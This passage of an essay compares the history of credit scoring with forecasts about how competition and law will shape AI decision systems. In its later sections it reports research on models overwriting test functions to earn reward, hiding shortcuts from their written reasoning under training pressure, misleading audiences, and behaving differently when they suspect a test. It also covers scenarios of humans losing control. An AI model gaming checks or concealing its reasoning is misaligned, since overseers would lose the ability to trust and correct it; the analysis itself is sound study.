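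Lenders have also been reluctant to audit themselves. Regulation B bans them from asking about race, but it allows voluntary questions that they use to test their own compliance. Kumar and colleagues report that very few lenders use this exception, possibly because they fear that the results would support claims against them. The end of the federal effects test may reduce this fear, but it also gives lenders less reason to run the tests. In May 2026 the CFPB also reduced public records by dropping reasons for refusal and prices from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

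Durand proposed that lenders make trial loans to people they would normally refuse, but none of these rules requires it. An auditor who reads every file can therefore confirm that the lender applied its cutoff consistently and gave accurate reasons, but still not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

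## Forecasts for AI drawn from this history

The history of credit scoring can support at least three forecasts about AI decision systems. The appearance forecast is that competition will favour cheap systems that look good on whatever buyers measure. The feedback forecast is that competition will reward accuracy wherever buyers see errors and bear the resulting losses. The legal forecast is that law and liability will determine which systems companies use, and companies will choose those whose decisions they can record and defend.

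### The appearance forecast

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that AI will help people most with goals they can easily measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than the crime it has prevented. As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the argument, people and institutions also find measurable goals easier, but the gap is much larger for machine learning. Companies may therefore keep optimising a measure long after it stops tracking what they want. The paper doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, but does not call any of the objections decisive.

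Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Natural selection occurs whenever things differ, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI products meet all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Being useful helps a product spread, but so does merely appearing useful. Hendrycks also expects companies to check a system's output carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money after months without a correction. A system whose errors are rare or hard to see could easily go that long without one.

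Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason why such mistakes might go uncorrected. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI. They also argue that economies and governments serve people's needs partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. Workers can strike and customers can boycott, but if AI does most of the work, people lose much of this power to make companies and governments fix what harms them.

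The history of lending is relevant to only part of this argument. Lenders who bought scorecards to save on credit bureau reports did base that choice partly on what they could easily count. But Hendrycks and Kulveit's group mainly worry that people could lose control of their future, and nothing in the history of scorecards resembles that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Christiano was less pessimistic in 2019 than the title of his essay suggests. In the comments under it, he said his median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

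### The feedback forecast

The strongest form of the feedback forecast requires only that errors cost buyers money, even if buyers don't understand AI or run careful tests. A lender with a bad model makes bad loans and must change the model or shrink, as Alchian's argument about competition implies. The Kenyan start-up, for example, dropped its first scoring model after most borrowers failed to repay.

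Hendrycks gives another example, although he uses it to show that products evolve. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer large advantages, such as preventing users from removing it. But users kept running into broken pages and error messages, and left for other browsers. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Users could tell without a study that the browser was failing, because every broken page interrupted what they were doing.

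On this forecast, accuracy should improve fastest in lending. It should improve more slowly in hiring, where employers see fewer of their errors, and slowest where a wrong refusal saves money for the company that bought the system.

### The legal forecast

If the law requires companies to give reasons, keep logs and treat people consistently, AI systems that help them do so should spread even if others are more accurate. A company may not learn for years whether its decisions were right, but it must be ready to defend any of them as soon as someone complains. Bankers in the 1970s could see the legal value of a scorecard without knowing whether it predicted better than their staff, and companies that buy AI systems today are often in the same position.

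Hendrycks gives two reasons for doubt. He expects that AI agents willing to break the law whenever the profits exceed the fines will outperform agents that never break it. He also describes how AI developers gave up legibility for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves to play better, but people could not inspect their reasoning in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, adds that people may use AI to build more intelligent systems that are even harder to interpret.

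There is also recent evidence that developers will give up legibility for performance. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. But no law requires a chess program to explain its moves, and choosing a reasoning technique is not a lending decision. These cases show that developers will give up legibility when they lose little by doing so, whereas a lender that must give reasons for refusals has more to lose.

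### A choice between two tools

A simple example shows when each forecast should hold. Suppose tool A costs $1 a case and makes an error in 10 percent of cases, while tool B costs $6 and makes an error in 5 percent. Each error does $200 of harm, and the buyer bears a share *s* of it. The rest falls on other people, such as applicants or patients. Tool A then costs the buyer 1 + 20*s* dollars a case on average, and tool B costs 6 + 10*s*:

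| Share of harm the buyer bears | Cost of tool A | Cost of tool B | Buyer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.00 | $6.00 | A |
| One quarter | $6.00 | $8.50 | A |
| One half | $11.00 | $11.00 | Either |
| Three quarters | $16.00 | $13.50 | B |
| All | $21.00 | $16.00 | B |

Tool B always costs $5 less per case if we count everyone's losses, but the buyer will choose it only if *s* is more than one half. In that case the feedback forecast is right. If *s* is less than one half, the appearance forecast is right, at least if the two tools look equally good to the buyer.

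The threshold depends on the tools' prices and the harm each error does. The buyer picks the more accurate tool when the harm it avoids, multiplied by *s*, is greater than the extra price. If each error did $2,000 of harm, the threshold would be 5 percent. If instead tool B's price fell to $2, the threshold would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Falling AI prices could therefore improve accuracy, because a buyer with little to lose from errors may still pay one extra dollar to avoid them.

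A buyer can act only on the errors it knows about. Suppose it bears 60 percent of the harm, and tool A costs it $13 a case while tool B costs it $12. If it traces only two-thirds of its share of the harm to wrong decisions, it will calculate as though *s* were 0.4. Tool A will then seem to cost $9 and tool B $10, so the buyer will choose tool A, which loses it more money. A lender makes this mistake if it counts defaults but not the profit it lost by turning away good customers.

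Liability has the opposite effect. Suppose a buyer bears 20 percent of the harm and its customers or patients bear the rest. If the law makes the buyer compensate them for half of their losses, *s* rises to 0.6 and the buyer switches to tool B. But people must notice an error and pursue a claim to be compensated. If they recovered their losses as rarely as patients in private Medicare plans overturn refusals, about 14 percent of the time, *s* would rise only to about 0.31 and the buyer would keep tool A.

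A law can also penalise poor records instead of errors. Suppose tool B cannot give usable reasons, and the buyer's lawyers expect this to cost $8 a case in fines and lawsuits. Even if the buyer bears all the harm, tool B now costs $24 a case and tool A costs $21, so the buyer chooses tool A, which is less accurate. If tool A is the one that lacks reasons, the same law leads every buyer to choose tool B, even a buyer that bears none of the harm. Such a law helps accuracy only if the more accurate tool is also easier to defend.

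### Selection in model training

Market competition takes years to select among companies. Developers can apply a similar selection to an AI model in hours by having it produce many answers, scoring them and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever scores the answers influences which kinds become more common, much as buyers influence which companies succeed.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the score comes from an audience. They had two small language models, Llama and Qwen, write pairs of sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches and gave their thoughts. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning pitches and to predict what the customers would think. They did the same with election campaign statements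 and with social media posts about news stories. A separate model checked the results against the product description, the candidate's biography or the news story:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
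| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

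Most of the changes were small. Llama wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly won more contests, so misleading customers does not seem to be why pitches won. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. When El and Zou asked people to compare 925 pairs of Llama's pitches, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time. This shows that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that false claims were the reason.

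The simulated customers saw only the pitches. They never received a watch case and found that it was not silicone, so a false claim did them no harm. In the example of the two tools, *s* would be zero. The experiment therefore gives some support to the appearance forecast in markets where buyers cannot see errors, but little evidence about markets where they can.

Frequent checking does not help much if a model can interfere with the check. *Steering RL Training* describes a small model that was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. It did this within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed.

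Google came across a related problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

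Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and 126 at the end. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

The run was small and did not feed into any product, and the 26 percent figure comes from features associated with shortcuts, not from confirmed cases. But in a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run.

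The analogy with scorecards fails here. A scorecard gives the barber's answers 183 points whether or not an auditor is watching, and nobody can train it to hide how it reached that total. A trained language model is more like the Equifax investigators, who changed what they wrote in response to what head office counted. Training can make a model do the same without anyone intending it.

### Cheap tests and quick replacement

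Buyers can test AI systems far more easily than lenders could test an investigator or a loan officer. Running 500 old cases through both tools in the example would cost $3,500. Tool A should make about 50 errors and tool B about 25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer with 20,000 cases a year that bears 60 percent of the harm would save $20,000 a year by choosing tool B, so the test would pay for itself in about two months. This strengthens the feedback forecast, because a buyer can learn which tool is better before suffering the losses.

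But the buyer must also know the right answer in each case, and a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A test measures only what someone thought to look for. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

AI systems can also be easy to replace. A company that rents a model over the internet may be able to switch to a rival's by changing a few lines of code, whereas Fair Isaac's customers had to pay for a new scorecard and teach their clerks to use it. Easy replacement weakens lock-in, which makes the feedback forecast more likely to be right.

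Systems that do more of a company's work will be harder to replace. Hendrycks expects a system that is tightly integrated into daily operations to survive longer than one that is simple to turn off, regardless of which is better. Christiano made a more extreme version of this point on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety. He said that if AI systems become much more powerful than people, people will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything, including the AI systems, will not want it reversed. Lenders did not have this problem with scorecards. A more ordinary obstacle already exists in hospitals, which tend to use the model that comes with their records software.

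### Explanations and recognised tests

A scorecard's points both determine the decision and explain it. When a language model explains a refusal, it generates more text, which may not describe what led to the decision. If regulators and customers judge a system by its explanations, developers have a reason to train models to write convincing ones. Google's accident shows how training on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

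This is a problem for the legal forecast, which depends on the assumption that a system with clear reasons and full records is easier to check. A company could meet a demand for reasons with text that is clear, polite and wrong. The appearance forecast becomes stronger, because the explanation can now look good too.

Software allows a better check than reading the explanation. If the explanation says the bank's model refused the barber because of his bad mark, an auditor can remove the mark and run the application again. If the model still refuses him, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A loan officer can't be tested this way, because he can't forget an applicant and judge him afresh with one fact changed. A law that required this test would make legibility much more useful for finding errors than a law that required only a letter explaining the decision.

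The auditor's check works only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about whether they will be caught. In one, a model that had been told not to write code considered doing it anyway, reasoned that its tool use would be visible, and wrote that it had "better abide" by the instruction. In another, the model considered whether hidden tests would examine its answer later. These examples show that models sometimes take possible checks into account, but not how often. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so developers take the problem seriously.

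Suppose tool B makes errors in 5 percent of test cases but 10 percent of real ones. A buyer that bears 60 percent of the harm expects tool B to cost $12 a case, but it actually costs $18, compared with $13 for tool A. A buyer that relies on the cheap test therefore chooses the wrong tool. This weakens the feedback forecast, but only for systems that can detect when they are being tested. A logistic regression that scores loan applications cannot, and neither could Epic's sepsis model. Buyers of language models would do better to compare decisions with later outcomes, or to mix unmarked test cases into ordinary work.

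### One error across many users

The effect of a tool's errors depends on how many companies use it, as well as on its error rate. Suppose reliable borrowers each apply to three lenders, and each lender's system wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. If the errors are unrelated, all three lenders refuse about one reliable borrower in 8,000. If the lenders use the same system with the same cutoff, they refuse the same people, so one in 20 is refused by all three.

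If three unrelated systems each refuse 10 percent of applicants, all three would refuse only one applicant in 1,000. Varied but less accurate systems can therefore leave fewer people shut out everywhere than one better system that every lender uses. Real systems are never fully unrelated, since lenders may all buy data from the same bureaus. No lender has a reason to buy a different system just to give people rejected by other lenders a second chance.

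Hendrycks expects AI systems to stay varied, partly because variety limits the damage when one kind fails and partly because users have different needs. In Arthur's model of competing standards, variety tends to shrink when each new user makes a system more attractive to the next. Companies that use different products may still share errors if those products are built on the same AI model.

The feedback forecast is weaker for errors that lenders share. When every lender overlooks the same thing, competition does little to correct the mistake, as the National Commission on Consumer Finance recognized in 1972.

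But shared errors strengthen the legal forecast. Few people would sue over a $200 loss, but if one tool decides a million cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong, losses of that size total $10 million, which is enough to interest lawyers and regulators. An outsider who finds the error has found one that affects every user, and the developer may be able to correct it for all of them with one update. Equifax could not have fixed thousands of investigators overnight, although an investigator's faulty report could harm only one person at a time.

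### What would count against each forecast

The appearance forecast would look doubtful if buyers who bear little of the harm from errors began paying extra for accuracy without legal pressure. For example, hospitals might leave their records vendor for a more expensive model after an independent test showed that it missed fewer patients. If companies that kept strict human oversight held their market share for many years, that would count against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Researchers could test the forecast for model training by repeating El and Zou's experiment with larger models and more kinds of audience. If false claims did not become more common even when the audience could not check them, the forecast would lose some of its best experimental support.

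The feedback forecast is that a buyer that bears the harm from its own errors will not keep an inferior system for long when a better one is available at a similar price. India's state banks already fit this poorly, because they were slow to adopt cheap credit checks, but one industry with protected banks does not refute the forecast. Much stronger evidence against it would be that, after a public test on real outcomes, lenders in open markets switched no faster than hospitals or insurers that bear less of the harm from their errors.

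Europe will provide a partial test of the legal forecast after December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin. If European lenders then choose the same kinds of model as similar lenders elsewhere, the law probably matters less than the forecast suggests. The comparison will take time because the Act largely exempts systems already in use. A preference for simple models would not prove that the law caused it, since lenders may find that simple models predict about as well as complex ones.

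The most informative case would be a model that is clearly more accurate on real loans but hard to explain. Under the feedback forecast, lenders would adopt it because it saves them money, while under the legal forecast, those who have to give reasons for their decisions would mostly avoid using it.
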